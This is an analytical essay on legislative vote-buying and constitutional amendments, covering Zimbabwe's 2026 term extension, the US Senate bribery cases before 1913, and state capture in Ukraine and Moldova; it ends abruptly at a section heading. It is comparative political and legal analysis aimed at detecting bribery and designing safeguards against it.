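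The money came from Wicknell Chivayo, a businessman who made his fortune largely from government contracts. In April he announced that he would give all 360 legislators US$10,000 each for "constituency development" and said that Mnangagwa approved. If a member refused, Chivayo might give the money to a former or aspiring member in the same constituency, which put pressure on members because refusing could fund a rival. The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwean President's Ally Pays Legislators $10k Each* notes that his statement did not mention the bill, whereas allAfrica's later report describes the offer as conditional on the bill passing. Chivayo withdrew the offer after senior figures in the ruling party objected.

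He then made gifts to individual members. In late April he offered the CCC's Susan Matsunga a new Toyota and US$50,000 for community projects after she praised the president. He insisted that this was "not an inducement" (allAfrica's *Chivayo Gifts Erstwhile Chamisa Loyalist a Vehicle, U.S.$50,000 for Singing Mnangagwa Praises* (2026)). Two more members, Remigious Matangira of Zanu PF and Samantha Murenyanyi of the CCC, received vehicles and cash after speaking for the bill and before the vote, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Mnangagwa's Constitutional Amendment Power-Grab Scheme Rocked by Bribing Scandals*. Murenyanyi's money was for constituency projects, but she holds a proportional seat and so has no constituency.

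Chivayo announced his offers to the legislators and to Matsunga on social media. The earlier estimates suggest that open offers are cheaper than secret ones, and a donor who gives publicly can also present the gift as generosity. The announcements don't show that the gifts changed any votes. Matangira's party backed the bill, and a member who has already spoken for a bill might have voted for it without a gift.

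Members stood to gain more from the bill itself than from what Chivayo offered. The bill moved the next general election from 2028 to 2030, so every member would keep a seat and a salary for two more years without facing voters. Like a threat, such a clause lowers every opponent's reserve price, and taxpayers bear the cost.

Members also had reasons to fear voting no. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Court Challenges Renew Diaspora Scrutiny of the 2030 Amendment* (2026) reports that the justice minister warned Zanu PF legislators that the party could recall them, and ruled out the secret ballot critics wanted. A provincial minister said he and the state security minister were tracking members' meetings.

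The government cites popular support for the bill. By its figures in allAfrica's *Constitutional Amendment Marks New Era for Zimbabwe* (2026), 537,102 of 540,037 written submissions (more than 99 per cent) backed it. That share is hard to take at face value, because 16 per cent of the votes in the lower house were against it and the country's human rights commission had reported intimidation at the public hearings.

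### Zimbabwe: what the courts have done

On 17 June, the day before the vote, the Constitutional Court dismissed the first challenges as defective (allAfrica's *Constitutional Court Throws Out War Veterans' Challenge to Mnangagwa Term Extension Bill* (2026)). On 30 June Reuben Zulu, a war veteran, asked the High Court to stop the bill because of the gifts. According to The Zimbabwean, his affidavit cites a law that forbids members to accept rewards connected with supporting a bill, whether before or after a speech. The High Court had not decided the application by early July, and Mnangagwa signed the bill on 7 July.

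Zulu wanted the court to discount the votes of members who had taken gifts. Removing the two he named would have left 214 votes, still 27 more than necessary. He also alleged that chief whips had distributed US$10,000 payments to legislators. Proof that 30 of the 216 had sold their votes would matter more, because the bill would have failed without them. In November Zimbabwe's Catholic bishops said they had seen no public sign of an investigation into the allegations (The Zimbabwe Mail's *Catholic bishops say CAB3 bribery and intimidation claims met with silence* (2026)).

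The stronger legal challenge is based on section 328(7) of the constitution, which says that an amendment extending a term limit can't benefit anyone who held the office before it was passed. The bill applied the longer terms to sitting officeholders "notwithstanding" that section. Veritas' *Constitution Watch 8/2026* (2026), a legal bulletin, argues that this needed a referendum, and that without one the president could not validly sign the Act. The bill's supporters reply that the limit of two terms is unchanged. The dispute is therefore about whether the length of a term is part of a term limit, and whether a parliamentary vote can override a rule written to restrain Parliament.

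Section 328(7) could give considerable protection if the court enforces it, because a sitting president gains little by paying for an amendment that helps only successors. Some voters have tried to apply the section to their own MPs. ZimLive's *Voters flood Constitutional Court to stop MPs from extending own terms* (2026) describes one case in which a voter from Nyanga North asks the court to declare that his MP must leave her seat in September 2028 even if the bill passes.

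The Constitutional Court heard two challenges on 18 November and reserved judgment. It postponed two others until January 2027. One applicant says that sponsors added ten provisions after public consultation ended. His lawyer, Lovemore Madhuku, wants the judges to strike down the whole Act. He reasonably argues that, as with any package deal, members may have voted for it because of the provisions that the judges would remove (allAfrica's *Constitutional Court Reserves Judgment in Challenges to Mnangagwa's Term Extension* (2026)).

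### Sierra Leone, 2026: changing the number needed

Sierra Leone's government needed the votes of 100 of 149 members to amend the constitution's electoral rules in 2026, and it had 96. The only account here is by Kanu (2026), an opponent of the amendments, in the *Sierra Leone Telegraph*. Opposition members alleged that they had turned down large sums for their support. The Speaker then ruled that a simple majority was enough, and the opposition walked out.

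The bribery claims are unproven, and Kanu reports only rumours of a later bill to lengthen the president's term, but his account of the ruling still matters to an assessor. If a Speaker can decide which majority applies, and no court will correct a wrong decision, the buyer needs one person instead of four. The capture cost is then at most the Speaker's reserve price, whatever threshold the constitution sets. Peru's 1996 law had much the same effect because it let an ordinary majority decide what the term limit meant. The assessor should therefore find out who interprets the amendment rule, who appoints that person and how quickly a court could intervene.

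### Nigeria, 2006: a bid that failed

Nigeria's constitution limits presidents to two four-year terms, and Olusegun Obasanjo's second was due to end in 2007. His supporters put a third term into a bill with many other constitutional changes. The bill needed two-thirds of each house (73 of 109 senators and 240 of 360 representatives), then approval from 24 of the 36 state assemblies. Press reports alleged offers of about 50 million naira per member, close to US$400,000. Obasanjo has denied that he sought a third term.

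On 16 May 2006 the Senate refused by voice vote to give the bill a second reading, which ended the attempt. Nobody recorded individual votes, so the size of the opposition is unknown.

If the alleged price was real, the buyers offered about twice as much per vote as the figure on the Brazilian tapes. Their rivals also had a great deal to lose, since the vice-president, Atiku Abubakar, and other powerful politicians wanted the presidency themselves. By the method used earlier, securing both houses would have cost nearly six times what the opponents would spend, and securing the state assemblies would have roughly doubled that. The same method gives about five times for Brazil, where the threshold was lower and the states had no vote on ratification.

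The debate was also on live television, so voters could see what their senators said, which made it riskier to support the bill openly. Shortly before the Senate vote, security agents raided one broadcaster, Africa Independent Television, and took a documentary about earlier leaders' attempts to stay in power. The high threshold, the rivals and the publicity all worked against the bill, but one case isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

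### Sellers, proof and outcomes

The table leaves out Peru because Montesinos's payments served a different purpose. The second column shows how many yes votes would have had to change to no for the measure to fail.

| Case | Changes needed to defeat it | Members linked to payments | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, first vote of deputies | 29 | 2 on tape, 3 others implicated | The amendment stood |
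| Colombia, committee vote | 1 | 2 convicted | The amendment stood until 2015 |
| Zimbabwe, lower house | 30 | 3 received or were offered gifts | In force, but under challenge |
| Sierra Leone | Already 4 short of two-thirds | None identified | The Speaker accepted a simple majority |
| Nigeria | Votes not recorded | None proven | The Senate rejected the bill |

Colombia is the only case where the known vote sales were enough to decide the result. Brazil's Supreme Court later refused to annul the pension amendment linked to the *mensalão* because too few sales had been proven. Under that standard, Brazil's 1997 amendment would also survive, and so would Zimbabwe's, judging by the evidence about named members. Colombia's probably would not, but the country's one-year limit on challenges had expired before anyone could prove the bribery.

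Suspicion usually arose early, but proof came late, if it came at all. Brazilians heard the tapes before the Senate's last vote, and Zimbabweans knew about the gifts before the first vote. In Colombia, the last convictions came almost eleven years after the committee voted. By then the president had served his extra term, and annulling the amendment could not have undone it.

These cases are a biased sample. Some purchases must have stayed secret, and investigators usually stop once they have identified a few sellers, so the number of bought votes in the table is a minimum. But presidents who counted the votes and gave up rarely cause a scandal, so the cases probably make supermajority rules look weaker than they are.

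Barring current officeholders from benefiting from an amendment lets a court decide, before the extra term begins, whether they can serve it. Zimbabwe's judges, for example, have until 2028 to rule. Letting a court reopen an amendment whenever evidence of bribery emerges, however late, would leave every election held under it open to doubt for years.

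## Compare with the sale of US Senate seats

Until 1913 state legislatures, not voters, chose the members of the United States Senate. A candidate needed only a simple majority, so these contests don't test a supermajority rule directly. But the Senate could investigate how its members had won their seats, and some of the alleged sellers testified under oath. The country eventually took the choice away from legislators and gave it to voters.

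### How a legislature chose a senator

Under a federal law of 1866, each house of a state legislature voted separately. If the houses did not agree on one person, they met the next day in a joint assembly, where members voted aloud, so a buyer could check every vote. A senator explains in *Pleadings in Contested Elections*, in Cannon's Precedents, that the winner needed a majority of the votes cast, with more than half of all elected members present. In a legislature of 100 with 51 present, 26 votes could be enough.

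The assembly had to vote every day of the session until it chose a senator. If the majority party split between two candidates, the voting could go on for months, and a candidate close to a majority needed only a few more votes. Deadlocks could also end without money. Scott's *Lincoln and Lorimer* describes how Abraham Lincoln, seeing that he could not win the Illinois seat, asked his supporters to vote for Lyman Trumbull, who then won on the tenth ballot.

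### Montana, 1899: a rival who did not need to outbid

William Clark's bribery came four years before the Montana mine shutdown. He had sought a Senate seat since 1888, but Marcus Daly, who ran the Anaconda Copper Company, had kept him out. On 10 January 1899, the day voting was due to begin, state senator Fred Whiteside showed the legislature $30,000 in cash and said it was a bribe from Clark and his agents.

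A grand jury heard 44 witnesses and indicted nobody. At the end of January, Clark won with 54 votes, nine more than he needed, according to *An Unjust Legacy* (Pitts, 2006), a thesis sympathetic to him. Whiteside had meanwhile lost his own seat in the state senate. *The Clark Investigation*, a newspaper report from the following January, lists Whiteside's successor, J. H. Geiger, as a witness in the US Senate's inquiry.

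The best-known figure for the bribes is $431,000 for 47 votes, or about $9,200 each. It comes from Christopher Connolly, a lawyer who supported Daly, so an assessor should treat it as an opponent's claim. Verdigris Project's *Butte, America's Story Episode 290* repeats the total and adds that Clark's side paid off mortgages and financed businesses, which would not appear in a count of cash.

A buyer with a rival would want a margin like Clark's, because Daly's side would have had to win back ten members, at a cost of about $92,000 ($9,200 each). Daly's side went to the US Senate instead. Montana's attorney general, a friend of Daly, gathered evidence, and the Senate's committee on elections heard 105 witnesses. Lawyers for Clark's opponents argued that Clark or his agents had paid 15 legislators. On 23 April 1900 the committee recommended that the Senate declare his election void.

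Clark resigned in May, before the full Senate could vote. The governor, who sided with Daly, was out of the state, and the acting governor, whom *Senator Clark Resigns* calls a friend of Clark, immediately appointed Clark to the seat he had just given up. Clark never took up the appointment. Daly died that November, and in January 1901 a new legislature elected Clark, who had been out of office for less than a year, to a full six-year term. Pitts writes that there were no charges of bribery this time.

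### Illinois, 1909: how many bought votes are enough?

William Lorimer was a Republican congressman and party boss in Chicago. In 1908 the sitting senator, Albert Hopkins, won the most votes in a Republican primary, but the result did not bind legislators, and he could not get a majority of them. The deadlock lasted from January 1909 until 26 May, when Lorimer won on the 95th joint ballot with 108 of 202 votes, six more than he needed. Nearly half of his votes came from Democrats, according to WBEZ.

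In April 1910 the *Chicago Tribune* published a confession by Charles White, a Democratic legislator, who said he had received $1,000 for his vote. Two more legislators, Michael Link and H. J. C. Beckemeyer, testified that Lee O'Neil Browne, the Democratic leader in the lower house, had given them money. A fourth, Daniel Holstlaw, said another state senator had paid him $2,500.

White's case looked like a straightforward purchase, but the other three were less clear. Link and Beckemeyer said nobody had promised them money before the vote, and Link had decided in March to support Lorimer. Holstlaw had already said how he would vote when he heard about the $2,500. Browne and the others the four accused denied everything.

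Most of the Senate committee disbelieved White. They also said that bribery could invalidate an election only if the winner had taken part in it or approved it, or if it had changed the result. Lorimer had 14 more votes than his opponents combined, so they concluded that four bribes could not have changed the result.

Senator Albert Cummins thought this way of counting was dangerous. If the three alleged bribers' votes were also corrupt, Lorimer had seven corrupt votes. Without them he had 101 of 202, one short of a majority. Lorimer's defenders wanted to subtract the seven from the total as well, which would have left him with 101 of 195 and a valid election.

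The table applies both methods to the two senators. Pitts gives the number of votes Clark needed, which implies that 88 or 89 members voted.

| Winner | Votes won | Bribed votes that undo the result, if the total stays the same | Bribed votes that undo it, if the total also shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorimer | 108 of 202 | 7 | 14 |
| Clark | 54 of 88 or 89 | 10 | 19 or 20 |

The 15 bribes alleged in Montana would therefore have cancelled Clark's election by the first method but not by the second. The first method treats a bribed member as an opponent who changed sides, and the second as someone who would otherwise have stayed away. The gap is wider under a rule of two-thirds of those voting. India's bill of December 2026 would have failed if 11 votes had switched, but a court that only struck out bribed votes would have needed to find 32 of them. The two methods give the same result when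 the threshold is a share of all members. A constitution that lets courts annul a bought amendment should therefore specify how to count bribed votes.

Senator Elihu Root objected to relying on a count at all, arguing that investigators only ever find a small part of the corruption. He noted that in England, proof of one bribed voter was enough to void an election. That rule avoids guessing at hidden bribes, but it would let an opponent void a valid result by arranging a single bribe.

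In March 1911 the Senate voted 46 to 40 to let Lorimer keep his seat. New charges then led to a second inquiry. Clarence Funk, the general manager of International Harvester, testified that a lumber merchant had asked him for $10,000 towards the $100,000 that the election had cost. Accountants found no trace of such a fund in the merchant's books. If the fund existed, the seat cost far more than the $5,500 that the four legislators admitted taking.

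On 13 July 1912 the Senate voted 55 to 28 to remove Lorimer, who had served three years. According to Infoplease's *William LORIMER, Congress, IL (1861-1934)*, the resolution declared his election invalid because of corrupt methods and practices, without addressing how many votes they had changed. Scott considers it unclear whether Lorimer knew about the payments, and quotes a biographer who thinks his reputation as a political boss may have hurt him as much as the evidence did.

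The Illinois legislators admitted receiving far smaller payments than Connolly alleged in Montana. Lorimer faced no opponent as rich and determined as Daly, and after 94 failed ballots members may have wanted to settle on almost anyone. But the Illinois figures come from sellers who had reason to admit as little as possible, and the Montana figure comes from the buyer's enemy, so part of the difference may reflect how the payments were reported.

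### How common were deadlock and bribery?

The Senate's historians count 45 deadlocks in 20 states between 1891 and 1905, a period with about 240 regular elections. They also count nine bribery cases brought before the Senate between 1866 and 1906, out of roughly 500 elections. Deadlocks were therefore fairly common and proven bribery was rare, though by Root's argument the nine cases are a minimum.

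The political scientists Wendy Schiller and Charles Stewart tried to look beyond the scandals by collecting more than 577,000 votes that legislators cast for senator between 1871 and 1913, available online at Brown University's *Electing the Senate*. In *Electing the Senate*, Schiller and Stewart (2017) find that parties controlled which party won a seat but had much less control over who the candidates were. That fits Illinois, where a Republican was always likely to win and the contest was over which one. A buyer in such a system only has to win a dispute inside the majority party, which should be cheaper than turning a legislature against its own party.

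Schiller and Stewart (2013) are also sceptical of direct election as a remedy, calling it "a promise unfulfilled" in *The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment*.

### What changed when voters took over

The Seventeenth Amendment, which took effect in 1913, gave the choice of senators to the voters of each state. A voter might sell a vote for a few dollars, but a buyer would need a great many votes. Frank Smith won the 1926 Senate election in Illinois by more than 60,000 votes, according to the U.S. Senate's account of the case. To reverse that result, an opponent would have had to win over more than 30,000 of Smith's voters, whereas seven legislators could have stopped Lorimer by changing their votes.

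In the earlier formula for a buyer with a rival, the number of voters hardly affects the price. Practical difficulties that the formula leaves out protect a large electorate, because someone has to find, pay and check on each seller. If each person approached has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, approaching seven people carries a 13 per cent risk of exposure, and approaching 30,000 makes exposure practically certain. Even so, large-scale bribery is possible where people tolerate it. After the election of 1910, a judge in Adams County, Ohio, convicted about 1,700 people, roughly a quarter of the county's voters, of selling their votes.

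Most buyers put their money into campaigns instead. William Vare spent $785,000 on Pennsylvania's Republican primary in 1926, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Election Case of William B. Wilson v. William S. Vare*. Prices had roughly doubled since 1899, so in real terms he spent a little less than Connolly's figure for Clark, although Pennsylvania had almost forty times as many people as Montana had in 1899. Frank Smith's money in Illinois came largely from Samuel Insull, whose utility companies Smith regulated as chairman of the state's commerce commission. The Senate refused to seat either man.

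Campaign money is less dangerous than bribery in one respect, because opponents can answer an advertisement and voters can ignore it. But the winner may feel indebted to whoever paid for the campaign. Campaign spending by AI companies raises the same concern.

That debt matters more if voters supervise senators less closely than legislators did. Gailmard and Jenkins (2009), in *Agency Problems, the 17th Amendment, and Representation in the Senate*, assume that a legislature knows more about its senator's actions than ordinary voters do. They predicted that direct election would make senators more responsive to state public opinion but also freer to follow their own preferences. Their data supported both predictions, and they found no similar change in the House of Representatives, whose elections the amendment did not affect. Senators with more freedom may have more influence to sell, but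 the study did not test whether anyone bought it.

The amendment also left a way to buy a seat from one person, because a state legislature can let its governor fill a vacancy until the next election. Montana's acting governor had tried to fill a vacancy with Clark in a similar way. In 2008 federal agents recorded Governor Rod Blagojevich of Illinois trying to sell the seat Barack Obama had left (Shedd 2012). The state legislature removed him from office the following January.

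A drafter can apply the same remedy to constitutional amendments by requiring a referendum after the legislature's vote. If we treat the voters as another chamber that decides by simple majority, the price of passing an amendment that needs two-thirds of one chamber rises from about three times a rival's spending to about five times. The estimate is rough because the money would go into persuasion instead of payments for votes. A referendum protects most when opponents can also afford to campaign.

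### How the reform passed

The House had approved direct election several times before 1900, but the proposal also had to pass the Senate, whose members had been chosen by state legislatures, and then be ratified by those legislatures, which would lose the power to choose senators. On 28 February 1911, the day before the first vote on Lorimer, the proposal fell four votes short of two-thirds in the Senate. Elections had already replaced some of the members, and in June the new Senate approved it 64 to 24. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits the Lorimer scandal with the breakthrough and notes that Lorimer voted no.

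Reformers had also spent years reducing the power that legislatures would lose under the amendment. Many states held primaries for senator, and in Oregon candidates for the legislature could promise in advance to elect whoever won the popular vote. In 1909 Oregon's Republican legislature kept that promise and elected a Democrat. Senators who had already won popular contests had little reason to fear direct election. The Heritage Foundation (2018) argues that even if the country repealed the amendment, legislators would have strong incentives to hand the choice back to voters in this way.

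The reformers could also seek a constitutional convention, which Congress must call if two-thirds of the states ask for one. By 1911 the number of applications was close to that total. Senators who opposed direct election therefore risked losing control of the amendment's wording without saving the old system.

State legislators had their own reasons to ratify. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Seventeenth Amendment* puts deadlock first among four explanations for the states' eagerness. Choosing a senator could take up much of a session, as it did in Illinois, and legislators who blocked the change would have had to defend a system that their voters associated with bribery. Congress sent the amendment to the states in May 1912, and they ratified it in less than a year.

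## Compare with legislatures captured by business after communism

A business that wants favourable taxes, licences and customs duties needs legislators year after year, whereas someone buying a US Senate seat needed them only until he won it. In the 1990s the parliaments of the former Soviet bloc were writing the rules of new market economies, including rules on who owned what, and some firms paid for rules that favoured them.

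Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), call this state capture. They distinguish it from administrative corruption, in which officials are paid to bend existing rules. A firm that bribes a customs inspector to ignore a duty commits administrative corruption, while one that pays members of parliament to abolish the duty commits state capture. International IDEA's *State Capture* (2025) uses a wider definition in which the captors may sit inside the government. This fits Ukraine and Moldova better, because the people accused there are mostly politicians.

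### What firms reported in 1999

The evidence comes from interviews with managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Interviewers asked how much private payments to public officials had affected each firm's business, with separate questions about parliament, presidential decrees, the courts, the central bank and party funding. The table gives the answers about parliament for eight countries.

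| Country | Firms significantly affected by the sale of parliamentary votes |
|---|---|
| Ukraine | 44% |
| Moldova | 43% |
| Azerbaijan | 41% |
| Latvia | 40% |
| Russia | 35% |
| Poland | 13% |
| Hungary | 12% |
| Uzbekistan | 5% |

*Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* (Hellman and Kaufmann, 2001) reports samples of only 125 to 150 firms in most countries and 250 in Ukraine. With samples of that size, each of the top four figures could be wrong by six to eight percentage points, so their order is unreliable. But the gap between Moldova and Hungary is far too large to be due to chance.

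Few managers can see a bribe change hands, so many of those surveyed were probably repeating what they had read or heard, and a country with a lively press may look worse than one where nobody reports on bribery. Uzbekistan's president made the important decisions, so firms had little reason to buy votes in parliament, and the country's 5 per cent probably doesn't mean that its legislators were honest. The survey also doesn't show how many votes anyone bought, or whether the buyers could have reached two-thirds.

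Hellman and his colleagues also identified "captor" firms, which had themselves paid to influence laws or regulations. In countries with a lot of capture, these firms grew more than twice as fast as others and were over five times as likely to report that their property rights had become more secure, according to *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later statement to South Africa's inquiry into state capture. In countries with little capture, paying brought few advantages.

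Growth could also partly cause bribery, since a fast-growing firm has more money for bribes and officials have more reason to demand them. The firms that paid may not have been better off than they would have been in an honest country. Firms in high-capture countries grew on average at somewhat less than half the rate of firms in low-capture countries. If a tenth of them were captors and grew twice as fast as the other firms there, the captors still grew more slowly than the average firm in a low-capture country. But a single firm can't choose to operate in an honest country, so it may keep paying in a system that makes nearly every firm poorer.

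Researchers have not improved much on this evidence. A World Bank paper, *State Capture Analysis* (2019), says that empirical evidence of such behaviour remains limited.

### Paying for one vote or for all of them

A buyer with many bills to pass can pay members a retainer, a regular payment for voting as instructed, instead of buying each vote. Suppose a member votes on ten bills a month. Each bill is equally likely to be one the member would support for free or one that would take a payment of 10 to make up for the harm to their conscience or reputation, and the buyer can't tell which are which. To be sure of every vote separately, the buyer has to offer 10 each time, or 100 a month. A retainer of 60 is enough if the member loses the whole month's pay for one disobedient vote. On average, it takes 50 to make up for all ten votes. Even if the member objects to the first bill, it takes only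 55 on average, which is 10 for that vote and an expected 5 for each of the other nine.

A retainer is much less reliable when an unusual vote comes up. A member who refuses to support a constitutional amendment at the end of the month loses that month's 60, plus an average surplus of 10 for every further month the arrangement would have lasted. With two years to go, the total loss is 300, so the member will refuse if supporting the amendment would cost him or her more than that. In the last month before an election, the limit is only 60. Above the limit the buyer has to pay extra, so an investigator who already knows about a retainer should look for additional payments around the date of the amendment.

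Retainers also make it hard to prove that money bought any one vote, because no payment is tied to a particular bill. But each payment is another chance of being caught. If 20 members were paid every month and each payment to a member carried a 2 per cent risk of exposure, the scheme would almost certainly come out within a year. The true risk may be much lower, because members who have taken money once would incriminate themselves by reporting it.

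### Ukraine: five members and a messenger group

On 29 December 2025, Ukraine's National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) and a specialised anti-corruption prosecutor's office notified five members of Servant of the People, the president's party, that they were suspects in a vote-selling scheme. Censor.NET's *Five Servant of People MPs served suspicion notices over bribes* reports allegations that the organisers sent bill numbers and voting instructions to a WhatsApp group and that members usually received between $2,000 and $20,000 in cash at the start of the next month. The amount allegedly depended on a "voting effectiveness indicator" that combined their votes with their attendance.

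Attendance would have mattered to such a buyer because passing an ordinary law in the parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, takes votes from 226 of its 450 members, however many turn up.

Babel reports that prosecutors allege one suspect received more than $145,000 in November and December 2025 to pass on to others. If each member received $5,000 in both months, the monthly figure investigators give for that period, the money would have paid for about 14 or 15 members. Others may have distributed more, but that sum alone suggests that someone was buying votes to top up a majority rather than buying a whole parliament.

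The price also changed over time. The head of the prosecutor's office, Oleksandr Klymenko, has said that payments reached $20,000 a month in some periods before Russia's full-scale invasion and stopped in the first half of 2022. According to Kravchenko's *The SAPO head*, Klymenko said they resumed at $1,000 to $2,000, rose to $5,000 and later fell to $3,000, with penalties for some members. The pause fits the idea of a reserve price, because members who agreed on how to respond to the invasion needed no payment to vote together.

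These remain accusations. The High Anti-Corruption Court set bail for the five suspects at between 16.6 million and 40 million hryvnias each (very roughly $400,000 to $900,000), but that didn't decide whether they were guilty. All five had voted in July 2025 for a law that took away the independence of NABU and the prosecutor's office, which gave the investigators a grievance. Any members who feared investigation also had a motive to vote for the law.

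### Ukraine: the accusation against Tymoshenko

In January 2026 the same bodies accused Yulia Tymoshenko, a former prime minister who leads the opposition party Batkivshchyna, of offering money to members of other parties. NABU says that she began talks after investigators had exposed the alleged payments in December 2025, and that she proposed a long-term arrangement of regular payments in advance (Interfax-Ukraine's *MP Tymoshenko suspected of regular cooperation with MPs for illegal remuneration*). Members would have been told how to vote and sometimes to stay away.

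Absences could have helped her block a bill in the Rada, but not pass one. If the allegation is true, she wanted the power to stop the government at least as much as the power to legislate.

Tymoshenko rejects the accusation. In October 2026 the court cut her bail from 33 million hryvnias to 266,000, and she said the case was "falling apart before our eyes", according to Censor.NET's *HACC reduces Tymoshenko’s bail from UAH 33 million to UAH 266,000*. Her lawyers had argued that she was complying with the court's conditions, so the cut is weak evidence of how strong the case against her is. A brief by two former judges of the European Court of Human Rights, in Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *The Yulia Tymoshenko Case*, is a more serious challenge. It raises possible entrapment, limits on the defence's access to evidence, and signs of a political purpose behind the prosecution.

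Accounts differ on when the case reached court. Regionews reported on 1 December 2026 that investigators had sent the indictment to court, but in July an appeals chamber had already refused to move the case to another court (Censor.NET's *Tymoshenko case* (2026)). If convicted, Tymoshenko faces five to ten years in prison.

Much larger numbers have circulated since, and they measure different things.

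| Stage | Members of the present Rada | When |
|---|---|---|
| NABU has opened a case | More than 60 | September 2026 |
| Notified as suspects | 41 | Earlier in 2026 |
| Convicted of corruption | 4 | November 2026 |
| In prison | 1 | November 2026 |

The first figure comes from a NABU official's interview with the *Financial Times*, as reported by the Russian state agency TASS in *NABU investigating more than 60 Ukrainian lawmakers*. The last two come from Vasylchenko (2026) in DSnews. The counts cover all kinds of corruption, including embezzlement and false asset declarations. Anatolii Hunko, the member in prison, took a bribe over a lease of state farmland, and Serhii Kuzminykh, the fourth to be convicted, took one over medical equipment.

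The NABU official worried that there might eventually be enough members under investigation to change the law. Sixty members are well short of the 226 needed, but they would all gain from weaker investigators, so nobody would have to pay them to vote together.

### Moldova: a party that grew between elections

Vladimir Plahotniuc was Moldova's richest businessman and the dominant figure in its Democratic Party. The party won 19 of the 101 seats in the 2014 election, but by 2018 it had 42 members of parliament, most of them recruited from other parties. The largest group was 14 Communists, who left their party together in December 2015. Moldova's constitution bars binding instructions to members, so they could change sides without losing their seats.

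Opponents said Plahotniuc had used money and the threat of prosecution to recruit them. He has denied wrongdoing, and most of the individual deals remain unproven. *Moldova: The Captured State on Europe's Edge* nevertheless treats the sale of votes as a regular feature of the country's parliament.

Longhurst (2020) suggests that Moldova was exposed to capture because it was a small state with fewer oligarchs, so fewer people could veto rules that favoured one of them. In terms of the earlier estimates, Plahotniuc had few rivals with the money to bid against him, whereas Ukraine had several competing oligarchs who could bid against one another.

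His influence collapsed quickly after the February 2019 election, when the pro-Russian Socialists and a pro-European alliance, who agreed on little else, joined forces to remove his party from government. It gave up power in June, and Plahotniuc left the country. But members kept switching parties, and former Democratic Party members soon formed a new group in parliament. The trade weakened only when voters replaced the members. In the 2021 election the Democratic Party won no seats, while President Maia Sandu's party won 63 (U4). Greece extradited Plahotniuc in September 2025 to face charges over the theft of about $1 billion from Moldovan banks.

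### Have retainers ever produced an amendment majority?

Amending Ukraine's constitution takes 300 of parliament's 450 votes, 74 more than an ordinary majority of 226. Paying those 74 members retainers of $5,000 a month each would cost about $4.4 million a year, which many Ukrainian businessmen could afford. But no one has proved that retainers produced an amendment in Ukraine or Moldova.

The alleged payments of 2022 to 2025 could not have bought a constitutional amendment, because Ukraine's constitution forbids amendments under martial law, which has applied since the invasion. Even if martial law ended before an election, 300 votes would be harder to reach in the present Rada than the two-thirds requirement implies. Stavniichuk (2026), in Glavcom, counts 47 constituencies without a member. At most 403 members could vote, so an amendment would need at least 74 per cent of them, and 104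 could block it.

Earlier votes suggest that an ordinary majority is hard to expand to 300. In April 2004, under President Leonid Kuchma, whose allies were widely suspected of buying and pressuring members, an amendment to reduce the next president's powers won 294 votes. A revised version passed with 402 votes that December, during the mass protests of the Orange Revolution, as part of a package that let both sides accept a repeat of the presidential election. In 2015 an amendment on decentralisation won 265 votes at its first stage and never reached the final vote.

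Moldova's record is similar. A constitutional amendment needs the votes of 67 of the 101 members of parliament. In October 2018 Plahotniuc's party tried to write European integration into the constitution. Only about 60 members voted for it, although several parties outside his control supported the aim.

The closest case to a bought constitutional supermajority is the Brazilian pension amendment linked to the *mensalão*, but too few votes were proven to have been sold to change the result. Peru's monthly payments were for an ordinary majority. The evidence is weak either way, because successful payments may never have been discovered and few of these buyers needed an amendment.

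In Ukraine and Moldova, constitutional courts changed the constitution without a supermajority vote in parliament. Viktor Yanukovych became Ukraine's president in 2010, and defectors from the opposition gave him an ordinary majority of 235. That September, after several judges had been replaced, the Constitutional Court annulled the 2004 amendment because of a procedural fault, which restored the stronger presidency. In March 2016 Moldova's court annulled an amendment from 2000 on similar grounds and brought back direct presidential elections. Critics accused the Moldovan court of serving Plahotniuc. Its judges resigned in June 2019, days after they had tried to dissolve the new parliament and then reversed their decision.

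Nobody has proved that anyone bought either ruling, and both amendments may have been defective. But the courts reopened one after almost six years and the other after more than fifteen. A one-year limit on such challenges, like Colombia's, would have prevented both annulments. A drafter who wants courts to strike down purchased amendments could allow late challenges only with proof of bribery and keep a short limit for all other defects.

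## Decide which votes should be secret

Investigators in Ukraine allege that the organisers of the monthly payments graded members of parliament by how they had voted. They could have done this because the parliament publishes each member's votes. If the votes had been secret, a member could have taken the money and voted freely, and the organisers could have graded only attendance.

The secret ballot protects ordinary voters from bribery and threats. The case for extending it to legislators is weaker, because they vote on behalf of other people, who need to know how they voted. A drafter therefore has to weigh how much secrecy would raise the price of buying votes against the information it would keep from voters.

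### Private votes and votes that nobody can prove

Casting a vote in private isn't enough to stop a sale, because a member can photograph the marked ballot paper and show the picture to a buyer. Italy banned camera phones from polling booths in 2008 for this reason. A sale becomes risky for the buyer only if the vote is unverifiable, meaning that voters can't prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to.

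In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections* (1994), the computer scientists Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra showed that earlier designs for verifiable electronic voting lacked this protection because they left voters with a receipt that could prove to others how they had voted. An ordinary polling booth gives no receipt, so a buyer cannot check what the voter says. Benaloh and Tuinstra tried to give verifiable systems the same property, which cryptographers call receipt-freeness, but other researchers later showed that their design lacked it too.

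*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, by Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, points out that even with a receipt-free system, a buyer can pay people not to vote, tell them to fill in the ballot at random, or obtain their passwords and vote for them. A system is coercion-resistant if voters can appear to obey such instructions while voting as they like. In the paper's design, each voter has a secret credential and can give the buyer a false one. The count leaves out votes cast with false credentials without revealing whose they were.

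The counting work grows with the square of the number of voters, so the design suits only small elections, such as those in a legislature. But it also requires that nobody can tell who has voted. Everyone in a chamber can see who is there, so a legislature's secret ballot can be receipt-free but will rarely be coercion-resistant.

Juels and his colleagues also exclude ballots on which voters write a name, because a buyer could ask each voter to write something recognisable. In Italy, members of parliament and regional delegates elect the president by secret ballot, writing the candidate's name on the paper. In 2013 a small left-wing party reportedly had its electors write "R. Prodi" so that the count would show they had supported Romano Prodi. A ballot on an amendment should therefore offer only a printed yes and no.

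### Paying for the result

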